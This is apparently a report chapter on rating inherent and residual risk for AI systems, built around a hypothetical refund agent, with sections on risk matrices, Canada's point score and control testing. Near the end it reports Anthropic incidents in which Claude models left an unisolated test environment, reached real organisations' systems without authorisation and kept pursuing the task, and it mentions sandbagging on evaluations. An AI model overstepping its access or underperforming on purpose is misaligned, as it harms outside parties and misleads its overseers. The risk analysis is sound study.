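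The option to change the scope is hard to apply because the same change can also be described as a new control. For example, the body could send every claim in poor English to a human clerk. If the officer calls this a narrower scope, the inherent rating drops to low and the full assessment is no longer required, but if the officer calls it a new control, the rating stays at medium. The clerks do the same work either way, and an honest officer could defend either description. Whoever approves the rating should therefore ask whether anything enforces the narrower scope or whether it exists only on the form.

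The baseline has changed between versions of the tool. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI impact assessment tool*, 21 volunteer agencies tried an earlier draft between September and November 2024. Under the draft's accompanying guidance, *Threshold assessment*, assessors considered how "existing or planned risk controls" affected likelihood and consequence. The December 2025 definition leaves out planned controls. A body that intended to install a filter to halve wrong payments could have put the agent's loss at $10,000 a day under the old wording and $20,000 under the new. Someone comparing the two assessments would think the risk had doubled, even though only the form had changed.

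### The case that the rating is empty

Ehrlich's essay describes a 2023 paper by Carl Gibson, *The nonsense of inherent risk*, which calls the usual risk-management version of inherent risk "confected nonsense". Gibson limits the criticism to risk management and accepts that the term means something different in other fields. The paper makes several separate complaints, some stronger than others.

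One objection is that nobody can picture the world without controls. Slabotsky describes clients who could not get comfortable with their present controls until they knew the inherent risk. Their "no controls" scenario excluded only some controls, and they had not specified which. A scenario with none would have had no background checks on employees and no locks on any door, so almost every risk would have been high. The FAIR Institute's workgroup makes the same objection and adds that even a new project starts with many protections already built into its surroundings. This is a strong argument against COSO's wording, but it has little force against a baseline with a stated list of excluded controls.

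The workgroup also objects to combining many possible harms in one rating. For example, the refund agent can pay a fraudster or reveal a customer's address. If the retailer gives the agent one inherent rating of "high" and one control rating of "strong", the control rating may reflect only the payment cap, which does not protect addresses. Subtracting one rating from the other would then make the privacy risk look smaller than it is. The retailer can avoid this by rating each harm separately and crediting each control only against the harms it affects.

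*The Inherent Risk Fallacy*, an article by the consultancy Paladin Risk, criticizes treating the gap between inherent and residual ratings as evidence that controls work. Its example is corruption in a council's planning department. Assessors imagine the department without controls and rate the risk "high". They then rate it with controls, usually without evidence, and get "medium". They conclude from the drop that the controls work, although the second rating already assumed that. When asked for proof, people in risk workshops tend to reply that nothing has happened, which may only mean that they have been lucky. Paladin Risk would drop inherent risk and keep a current level, supported by evidence about each control, and a target level. However, a current rating made without evidence would be no better than the guesses it replaced.

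Ehrlich's remaining objection is to the word "inherent," which means permanent and inseparable. A manufacturer can control where and when dynamite explodes, for example, but cannot make it stop being explosive. A number that falls when someone adds a control is not inherent in this sense, so Ehrlich would call it gross risk and keep "inherent" for dangers that belong to the nature of a thing. The calculation would stay the same. Ehrlich still wants a screening level of risk without controls, which is most of what the defenders want.

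### What the rating is good for

The FAIR Institute's workgroup had doubts about the idea but thought it helpful for deciding which systems or suppliers to study first. The $5 million figure works well for this. It can be calculated from just the number of claims and the limit on each, and it puts the refund agent far above the system that drafts replies for clerks to read.

The rating can also reveal key controls, such as the office building's guard. To remove much of the vagueness, Protecht suggests that assessors first list the controls, meaning specific actions the organisation takes to reduce the risk. They then ask how large the risk would be without the listed controls, assuming everything else stays in place. For the office building, they would list the guard but not the doors and windows, which any office would have. For the refund agent, they would list only the payment cap. The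 risk is $80,000 a day without the cap and $20,000 with it, so the cap is worth about $60,000 a day and an auditor knows to test it.

The $80,000 estimate is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the agent would still make 200 mistakes a day without its cap. An agent that paid out thousands of dollars at a time would probably attract more fraudsters, and more skilled ones. According to Protecht, the likelihood of a fraud depends on whether someone is dishonest, how skilled they are and whether the attempt would succeed. An assessor can estimate the chance of success with some thought, but it is close to impossible to know whether someone is dishonest. The estimate is more reliable for honest errors, such as misreading an order number, because those do not depend on how much the agent can pay.

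Shahrukh (2026), the head of internal audit at a Saudi logistics company, defends the concept of inherent risk. *Rethinking Inherent Risk* treats it as a set of underlying characteristics that remain whatever the organisation does about them, and uses it to explain why some risks need more monitoring than others. This is close to Ehrlich's dynamite example, so Ehrlich, a critic of the concept, and Shahrukh, a defender, give it almost the same meaning. Srivastava's rule that controls never lower the inherent class is also consistent with that meaning.

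### Whether auditors really leave controls out

Auditors have been making this rating the longest, and their standards explicitly require them to leave out the company's controls. *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?* (Miller, Ramsay and Cipriano, 2012) compares the standards with what practising auditors said in a survey and interviews.

If an auditor's initial estimate of the risk of a misstatement assumes no controls, learning about the controls can only lower that estimate or leave it unchanged. Suppose an auditor puts the risk at 40% and then discovers that nobody at the company checks the bank statements. If the 40% already assumed no controls, it should stay the same. An auditor who raises the estimate to 60% must have been assuming that somebody checked the statements.

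Miller and colleagues found signs that auditors presumed controls worked to some degree when they assessed inherent risk. Some might also raise their assessment of the overall risk of misstatement when they learned of a weak control. Auditors who do this may rate inherent risk too low and then do too little testing. The researchers suspect that standard-setters contributed to the problem by suggesting, in other guidance, that auditors combine inherent and control risk in one assessment.

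The study had a small sample and covered few risk factors, so it cannot establish how common the habit is. It is still a warning for people who rate AI systems, because auditors have training, a written definition and a regulator, and most AI assessors have less of all three. Following the researchers' logic, the retailer can easily test its own rating by asking the assessor whether learning that the payment cap had failed would raise the inherent figure. If it would, the assessor has already counted the cap as a control, even if the rating is labelled "inherent" on the form.

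### Controls trained into the weights

The retailer can switch off the agent's payment cap in a test account, send the agent some claims and see what happens. It can't do this with many of the model's own safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests by changing the same weights that the model uses to read an invoice or write a polite reply, so the retailer has no switch that removes only the refusals. Customers only use the trained version, so there is no record of how the product behaves without that training.

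Suppose the developer has trained the refund agent's model to be wary of impersonators. Some of the agent's correct decisions are due to that training, but the retailer cannot tell how many. Without it, the agent might pay wrongly on 3% of claims, or on 50%. At $100 per mistake, the inherent loss would be anywhere from $30,000 to $500,000 a day, which is too wide a range to be useful.

It isn't always clear what counts as a control, either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could help to cause severe harm, lists possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse requests and filtering certain dangerous facts out of its training data. A model trained to refuse may still contain those facts, and a cleverly worded request may extract them, whereas filtering leaves much less to extract. It therefore seems reasonable to leave refusals out of an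 inherent rating and to treat filtered data as part of the model, even though OpenAI groups both as safeguards. A developer who disagreed, and wanted to measure the risk without the filtering, would have to train another model on the unfiltered data.

### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI used to give its models ratings very similar to inherent and residual ones. Under the first version of the framework, a December 2023 beta (OpenAI, 2023), it scored each model twice in each risk category, once "pre-mitigation" and once "post-mitigation". Each score was low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its post-mitigation scores were all medium or lower.

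To get the later score, OpenAI's testers ran the capability tests again on the model with its safeguards in place. In the change log of the 2025 version, the company calls that approach "flawed" without giving a reason, but an invented example suggests one. A model that never refuses answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions correctly. The public version refuses 99 and answers one. The fall from 80 to 1 may overstate the protection, because the testers asked every question plainly, and an attacker who finds a disguise that works half the time could still collect about 40 correct answers. Repeating the test also doesn't measure protections that act after the model has answered, such as watching for suspicious accounts and banning them.

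OpenAI's April 2025 revision replaced the two scores with two reports. The Capabilities Report, which took over from the old scorecard according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, covers what the model can do. The Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, the evidence that they work, and an assessment of the residual risk. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, which had played no part in its decisions, and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. The company still distinguishes the risk before safeguards from the risk after them, but it no longer tries to measure both with the same test.

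For the capability half, OpenAI has to get around the trained-in refusals, so its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions. This may mean creating a separate variant. The testers choose the most capable settings and the best available supporting software, to match what a determined attacker could achieve. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, they would also retrain the model for the harmful task, because outsiders could do the same. If removing the refusals changed anything else in the variant, the results will also reflect that change, which the product doesn't have.

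OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, the framework's advice is to find a testing method that defeats the sandbagging or to assume a cautiously high result. The refund agent's $5 million, by contrast, is an upper limit that no hidden ability in the model can raise. A developer assessing what a model could help strangers do has no such limit.

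The 2025 version still appears to be in force, though OpenAI intends to replace it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting it because a model called Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its newer safety practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

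OpenAI rated Astra the way Srivastava thinks inherent risk should be rated. It kept the model in the Critical class even though it had prepared stronger safeguards for the release. It did change its assessment in response to new evidence, first judging that Astra might reach the threshold and then, after more evaluations, deciding that it had. The retailer can use this principle but not the thresholds, since OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

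### A baseline for the refund agent

The retailer rents its model and cannot order a variant without the trained-in safeguards, so it should count those safeguards as part of the baseline and record the model's exact version beside the rating. If an update from the developer weakens them, the agent's error rate will rise, and so will the inherent rating. This increase is correct because the retailer has lost a protection it never controlled.

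The retailer could reasonably count the payment cap as a standard control or leave it out. Counting it would base the inherent rating on the $20,000 that the retailer has measured, not the $80,000 that it has only guessed at. It would also give a sensible baseline for judging further controls, such as a filter or a human review. The inherent rating for October would then be $20,000 a day, with the cap and the model's training named as the controls already counted. Next to it, the retailer should record the $80,000 as the estimated loss if the cap fails, and the $5 million as the most that the agent could pay out in a day with the cap working.

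The entry also needs a date, because what counts as standard changes. A filter that is new this year may be standard in two years. Under a definition like the Australian one, it would then become part of the baseline, and the inherent rating would fall even though nobody had made anything safer. OpenAI avoids a similar problem in its threshold for biological weapons by comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021. The retailer can do the same by keeping October's list of counted controls for later ratings and recalculating the old rating whenever it changes the list.

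## Choosing a scale: risk matrices and point scores

The retailer's inherent rating for October is $20,000 a day. Most organisations would turn that into a word or a score before anyone senior saw it, so that a committee could compare it with the risk of a warehouse fire or a lawsuit. Some use a risk matrix, and others use a questionnaire that adds up points. Both methods discard information, including some that the retailer would need to notice that its agent had changed.

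### How to build a matrix

The designer of a matrix first divides likelihood and consequence into bands and gives each band a score. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, which summarises research by the petroleum specialists Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, gives a typical example in which a loss of $5 million to $20 million might be "severe" and score 5, and anything larger might be "catastrophic" and score 6. Five bands on each axis, the most common choice, make 25 cells. The designer colours each cell green for an acceptable risk, yellow for one to watch and reduce if possible, or red for one that must be reduced.

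All of this happens before anyone rates a risk, so the assessor only has to choose two bands and read off the colour. At $20,000 a day, the refund agent loses $7.3 million a year, which is "severe" on that scale. It would still be "severe" if the agent's error rate rose from 2% to 5% and the loss reached $18 million.

### What Cox proved

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known criticism, treats a matrix as a mathematical object and examines how well its ratings agree with the quantities behind them. One fault, which Cox calls range compression, is that very different risks can share a rating. In JPT's example, a loss of $20 million falls in the same band as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout.

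Another limitation is that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, which may be less than 10% for typical matrices. For example, a two-by-two matrix might score likelihood and consequence from 0 to 1, split each at 0.5, and define risk as their product. Risks in the "low" cell, where both scores are below 0.5, are then below 0.25, and risks in the "high" cell, where both are above 0.5, are above 0.25. The two "medium" cells hold risks from 0 to 0.5, so they overlap with both. The matrix can therefore rank two risks with certainty only if one is low and the other is high. If risks are spread evenly over the matrix, this is true of one random pair in eight.

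Cox's most serious result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their consequence rises. For these, the ratings can be worse than random. Take the same two-by-two matrix and suppose that every risk lies on the line

likelihood = 0.75 − consequence

Some points on that line are:

| Consequence | Likelihood | Rating | Likelihood × consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
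| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

The "low" risks are all larger than the "medium" ones. To see that this holds for every point, write the consequence as *c*. The risk is then

*c*(0.75 − *c*) = 0.140625 − (*c* − 0.375)²

A risk is "low" only if *c* lies between 0.25 and 0.5, which is within 0.125 of 0.375. The squared term is then at most 0.015625, so the risk is at least 0.125. Everywhere else on the line the squared term is at least 0.015625, so a "medium" risk is at most 0.125. No point reaches the "high" cell, because the two numbers would have to add up to at least 1. Using the matrix to rank a low risk against a medium one therefore always gives the wrong order, apart from ties at the boundary, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

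Real risks do not lie on a neat line, but the general pattern is common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that organisations work hardest to prevent the most damaging events, which makes those events rarer. If so, the problem should affect residual ratings more than inherent ones, because controls help to create the pattern. For instance, the retailer's payment cap leaves many small wrong payments and very few large ones.

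Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on 12 infections that Canadian patients might have caught from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The "low" category held risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, as Cox would expect. But the matrix put no real infection in a higher category than one that posed a greater risk. The researchers found such reversals only after adding four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the fault exists but had limited practical effect in this case. The study covered only 12 infections, and the researchers had to judge their severity, so it cannot establish how often the fault does harm elsewhere.

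### How people build and read them

To study how engineers use risk matrices, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a petroleum engineering library and found 527 papers. They dropped the 120 published before 2000, kept those that both recommended a matrix and showed one in use, and removed repeated examples, which left 30. Most of the 30 coloured their cells inconsistently, so that some red cells represented smaller risks than some yellow ones.

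Five of the 30 gave their worst band the lowest score, while the others gave it the highest. This choice can reverse a ranking when people multiply the scores. Suppose the refund agent makes small overpayments constantly (likelihood 5, consequence 1) and medium-sized ones occasionally (likelihood 3, consequence 3). The products are 5 and 9, so the medium-sized overpayments rank as worse. If 1 is the worst score instead, the small overpayments score 1 × 5 and the medium-sized ones 3 × 3. The products are still 5 and 9, but the lower number is now worse, so the small overpayments rank as worse.

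The researchers also found that a small change in the bands' boundaries could greatly change the order of the risks. They chose papers by people who recommended matrices, so the sample shows how advocates build them but not whether the resulting decisions were bad. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

Assessors also introduce errors. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, analysed matrices from industry and found signs that people cluster their likelihood ratings towards the middle of the scale and skew their consequence ratings upward.

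Finished matrices are also hard to read. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,426 members of the British public saw invented flood risks in one of four formats and answered 18 questions, such as which of two risks had fallen the most. People with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those given only a short paragraph of text averaged 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People given a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did slightly better than those given the text, averaging 7.75.

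A second experiment, with 1,273 people, changed the labels on the bands. Participants were told that each band stood for a likelihood or impact five times greater than the one before. Those who saw the bands labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 averaged 7.61 correct answers, and those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.39. The improvement remained after the researchers removed the questions that people could answer just by reading the new labels. Changing the labels takes little effort and is worth doing, though the group with the new labels still got more than two-fifths of the comparisons wrong. Few participants had used matrices before, and professionals might do better with the design they know.

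Colour may mislead professionals more than other people. Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Which risk should I fix?*, report further studies in which people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people showed this bias most. The bias could distort comparisons of inherent and residual risk on a matrix. On JPT's scale, a filter that cut a loss from $19 million to $6 million would leave it "severe", while one that cut a loss from $21 million to $19 million would move it out of "catastrophic". The second filter would look more effective on the matrix, although it saves only $2 million and the first saves $13 million.

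### The defence, and some repairs

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but argues that they mostly apply to matrices used alone. On this view, a matrix gets people in a workshop to discuss what could go wrong, and the discussion may be worth more than the rating. The matrix also separates risks that need attention now from those that can wait, and a risk's exact rank among the urgent ones matters little. Vatanpour and colleagues would similarly keep matrices as a way to start a discussion, provided that people don't treat the colour as the decision.

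This is a fair defence of the workshop, but it gives little reason to use the rating. If a government requires extra safeguards for every "medium" system, the rating determines the safeguards, whatever the participants said in the workshop. Cox also doesn't accept that a matrix is always good enough for rough sorting. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer reproduces, Cox says matrices can be "very useful" when likelihood and consequence rise together, but that it may be common in practice for one to fall as the other rises.

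Most of Talbot's fixes concern how risks and rating bands are worded. "Compromise of sensitive information" could involve a spy, a burglar or a clerk who emails the wrong person, and nobody can rate all three at once. Talbot wants the assessor to name the consequence, the asset, the source and the event. For the refund agent, one entry might be "financial loss (consequence) from the refund budget (asset) when fraudsters (source) get false claims approved (event)". Each band also needs an explicit definition, so that two people working separately would choose the same one.

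Cox's own fix is to restrict how the matrix is coloured. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the three conditions: every red risk must be larger than every green one, a small increase must not take a risk directly from green to red, and cells with similar risks should share a colour as far as the grid allows. A three-by-three matrix in three colours can meet these conditions in only one way, with the left column and bottom row green, the top right corner red, and the remaining three cells yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one valid pattern. In any larger matrix, the left column and bottom row must still be green.

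In a five-by-five matrix, that makes at least nine green cells. The earlier Australian matrix had only six "low" cells, so it breaks the rule if its lowest bands start at zero. Its designers may have had good reason to depart from the rule, which makes even a catastrophic harm green if its likelihood is in the bottom band, because that band includes likelihoods close to zero. An official who does not trust the likelihood estimate would sensibly prefer yellow.

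None of these repairs shows how unsure the assessor was. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025) asked healthcare professionals to rate the same scenarios on an ordinary matrix and on one where they could draw a rectangle covering the plausible likelihoods and consequences. The two methods produced systematically different ratings, particularly for likelihood. This does not establish which method was more accurate, but a wide rectangle does show the reader that the assessor was unsure.

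### Canada's point score

With a questionnaire, no one has to pick a cell in a risk matrix. Canadian federal departments must complete such a questionnaire before they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

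The risk points make up the raw impact score, which resembles an inherent rating. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 points, and questions about the impact on people and the environment up to 52. Questions about the algorithm, including whether the system will learn and evolve during use, can contribute at most 15. Adaptiveness, even in the narrow sense of learning during use, therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the possible score.

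If a department has at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off its score; otherwise the score stays the same. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

Suppose a department uses a copy of the refund agent to return overpaid fees, and the agent gets 95 risk points. The department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to get the discount, since 80% of 77 is 61.6.

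| Mitigation points | Score after any discount | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 56% | III |
| 61 | 95 | 56% | III |
| 62 | 80.75 | 48% | II |
| 77 | 80.75 | 48% | II |

Only the 62nd point of mitigation can lower the level, since the 61 points before it and the 15 after it have no effect. For many systems, even the 62nd does not change the level. A system with 110 risk points, for example, is at Level III with the discount (55%) or without it (65%). The level is therefore a poor measure of how much the safeguards help. However, limiting the discount to 15% stops a department from making a very dangerous system look harmless on paper. A system with all 169 risk points would still be at Level IV with perfect mitigation.

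The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can lower a system's rating because the department knows less about it. If the department did not know the facts about a rented model that account for 12 of the agent's 95 points, the score would be 83, or 49%, and the system would be at Level II without any discount. Australia's rule that assessors take the higher rating when unsure avoids this problem. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which presents a method for scoring the tests that developers use to compare AI models, also avoids it by assuming the worst likelihood and lowering it only for mitigations that the test's authors have put in place.

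The level determines what the department has to do. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at Level I or II could make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human had to make the final decision. Level III also required approval from the department's most senior official, and Level IV from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government began consulting on changes to the directive in autumn 2024, so some of these requirements may since have changed.

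In the example, the 62nd mitigation point could have removed the need for a person to approve each decision. That point might have come from a consultation or an audit trail, neither of which would stop a wrong refund. Applying the safeguards the directive requires does not lower the level by itself. A department has to complete a new assessment to change it.

Outside experts offer some protection against a convenient score. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert for Levels II and III and two for Level IV. The experts must check the answers and confirm the level before reviewing anything else. Departments also publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can check the arithmetic.

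### Ten failures a day from a one-in-a-million fault

Likelihood bands cause a problem for software that people use at very different volumes. Suppose the refund agent shows a customer somebody else's address on one claim in a million. That frequency would be "extremely low" on the scale that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from Britain's National Health Service. At 10,000 claims a day, the error would happen about once every 100 days. If the retailer licensed the agent to a marketplace with 10 million claims a day, it would happen there about ten times a day. An assessor who rated the likelihood per claim would choose the same band in both cases, because the agent's error rate would be the same.

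Rating the likelihood of at least one failure in a year has the opposite fault. If failures are independent, the earlier formula for a fraudster's repeated attempts also gives the chance of at least one disclosure in a year. For the retailer, with 10,000 claims a day, or 3.65 million a year, that chance is about 97%. For the marketplace, with 10 million a day, it is virtually 100%. Both would be "almost certain" on most scales, although the retailer should expect three or four disclosures a year and the marketplace 3,650.

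Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's example of a risk matrix that ranks two machines wrongly. One leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably belong in the top frequency band, and the second machine gets the higher rating because each of its leaks is worse. But the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. An AI system with many users is like the first machine, because each mistake may look trivial and the top band doesn't distinguish frequent mistakes from far more frequent ones.

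The simplest remedy is to record the failure rate per use and the number of uses separately, then multiply them. The retailer would write "one in a million claims, 10,000 claims a day, about four disclosures a year". If the volume changes, anyone can update the last figure without repeating the assessment. Canada's guidance sensibly mentions high service volumes as a reason to review an assessment more often, but a review will only help if the scale is able to show the change.

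Multiplication gives an average, but an adaptive system's failures may cluster. If a faulty update made the agent disclose an address on one claim in a thousand for one day, the retailer would have ten disclosures, more than it expected in two years. The formula would not predict this because it assumes that failures are independent, and these would all result from the same update.

A single cell also hides how much the failure rate varies between configurations. GPT-5.2's failure rate ranged from 2% to 72% across four of the scientific agent programs described earlier. Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of major threats, has divided likelihood into five bands, with boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. If an assessor used those bands for failure rates, the same model would fall into three of them, depending on the program. The middle one would fit some of the configurations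 but badly understate the worst one's failure rate.

The bands can also hide a gradual change. With JPT's loss bands and an average loss of $100, any error rate from about 1.4% to 5.4% makes the refund agent's annual loss "severe". That loss could almost quadruple without changing the rating. A slight further rise would make it "catastrophic", and a committee that had seen "severe" for a year might think something had suddenly gone wrong.

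### Ranges instead of bands

Krisper would replace matrices with estimates that give each quantity as a range. Suppose the retailer will change its prompts and products over the coming year, so it expects an error rate of between 1% and 4%. If it also expects an average loss of between $60 and $150 per mistake, then at 10,000 claims a day it would lose between $6,000 and $60,000 a day.

Those extremes are unlikely, since both quantities would have to be at their limits together. The retailer can estimate how likely different losses are with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an error rate and an average loss at random from the two ranges, multiplies them by 10,000 claims, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. If every value in each range is equally likely, the loss averages about $26,000 a day. It exceeds $20,000 in 65% of the runs and $40,000 in 14%. A loss exceedance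 curve plots these percentages for every amount, and managers can compare it directly with the loss they are willing to accept.

This solves several of the problems with a matrix. The result changes when the error rate rises from 2% to 3% or when the volume changes. A wide range shows that the retailer is unsure, whereas a matrix cell looks equally definite whether the assessor tested the agent or guessed.

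Ranges have weaknesses too, so Krisper goes too far in advising people to always prefer them. The simulation above assumes that the error rate and the size of the losses are unrelated. If a new fraud story raised both together, so that each was always at the same point in its range, the loss would exceed $40,000 in 27% of runs instead of 14%. The inputs look equally reasonable either way, and the retailer may have no data to choose between the two assumptions. The simulation also leaves out any harm that nobody thought to include, a problem that Krisper admits no method avoids.

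Past data may also be out of date. Talbot notes that a rule requiring smoke detectors can make ten years of fire statistics meaningless overnight. A developer's update can do the same to a retailer's records of its agent's mistakes. A range based on six months of claims describes the systems that handled those claims, so the retailer has to use judgement to widen it for the next system.

Sutherland and colleagues take seriously the worry that numbers make a guess look like a measurement, but they think vague words are more dangerous. They cite intelligence analysts who understood "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% one. Leaving out numbers can also make a commitment impossible to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI developers' plans for preventing extreme harm. It gave one plan 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance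 in numbers, because the plan referred only to "severe harm" and never defined it.

A harder objection is that some harms have no common unit. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed method for assessing AI risk, recommends ranks such as "minor", "moderate" and "severe" because the distance between psychological, financial and physical harms may not be measurable. The retailer could put a price on a leaked address, but the figure would mostly reflect its lawyers' estimate of a likely settlement. A customer hiding from a violent former partner would set the figure much higher.

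The retailer can still count the expected disclosures and describe in words what each might do to a customer, without converting the harm into dollars. Its October entry would then have two lines: a loss of $6,000 to $60,000 a day from wrong payments, with the assumptions behind the range, and about four disclosed addresses a year, some of which could endanger a customer. The retailer can add a colour afterwards if the committee wants one, as long as the figures stay beside it.

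## Testing how much the controls reduce the risk

The retailer expects its refund agent to lose between $6,000 and $60,000 a day on wrong payments. To reduce these losses, it plans to add a filter, which is a second AI model that reads each claim and blocks the ones that look false, and a team of clerks who check some payments before they are sent. How far the residual rating can fall depends on control effectiveness, the share of failures that a control stops under stated conditions, and the retailer can't learn that share just by buying a filter.

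### On paper, in design and in operation

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, auditors assess a control's design and operation separately. The design is effective if the control would prevent or catch errors when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. The operation is effective if people actually operate it that way.

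Only evidence that the filter works in operation justifies a lower residual rating, because a policy and a good design don't stop any payments by themselves. The filter might exist only in a policy document that describes it as reading every claim. It might exist but have a design fault. For example, if it receives the customer's message but not the order history, it can't detect a claim for something the customer never bought. Or it might be well designed but not running, because somebody switched it off during a busy weekend and forgot about it.

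The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff about it, watching it work, inspecting the records it leaves, and performing it again. Asking is never enough by itself. An auditor could perform the filter's work again by running last week's claims through it and comparing the results with the payments that went out. Tests provide stronger evidence if they cover a longer period or are done closer to the date of the rating. Auditors need less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than to conclude that it works, because one weekend of unfiltered claims is enough to show a failure.

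How much testing a control needs depends on what kind of control it is. The $500 payment cap is ordinary software that compares two numbers. If the live payment system pays $500 and refuses $501, there is little reason to try $502. The filter reads free text, so blocking one false claim doesn't mean it will block the next. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) suggests that organisations may need to replace pass-or-fail tests of such systems with acceptable error levels. It also recommends verifying that controls remain effective as models, data and prompts change, not just that they exist.

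Published catalogues mostly help organisations design their controls. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) pair each risk of AI agents with recommended controls, using a framework developed partly at Singapore's government technology agency. They expect "significant residual risk" to remain even after an organisation has installed several of these controls. A retailer could adopt every recommended control and still not know how many wrong payments its own filter stops.

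### The isolation that Anthropic relied on

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests had run without the control that was supposed to make them safe. After OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

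In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the environments, and neither company knew. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that come with its products, as it usually does when measuring what a model can do, which is safe only if the environment is sealed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

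The isolation wasn't operating in these environments, so its effectiveness was zero. An assessor who read the plans could still reasonably have rated it "strong", because the design was adequate. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The prompt was no substitute for isolation because it described the environment incorrectly and did not forbid anything or list off-limits systems. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write such boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

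Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Someone reading 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the six. Trying to reach an outside website from each environment before the test began would probably have exposed the fault in minutes. When a control either works or doesn't, testing it directly is much quicker than waiting for a failure to appear in the records.

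Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. By September, it had re-run parts of the first three incidents with altered evidence and concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, being willing to keep pursuing the task even if it could cause harm. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

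Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. Two controls had failed: the isolation, which nobody had checked, and the models' training, which Anthropic had tested in audits before release without finding misalignment this severe. The company has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, carry out its own investigation.

### What a clean test supports

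The retailer confirms that the filter is running, then tests it with 30 false claims written by its staff. The filter blocks all 30. A filter that misses some false claims could also block all 30, so the result doesn't show that the filter is 100% effective.

To see how often, suppose the filter misses a share *p* of false claims. It blocks any one claim with probability 1 − *p*, and it blocks *n* independent claims in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

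(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

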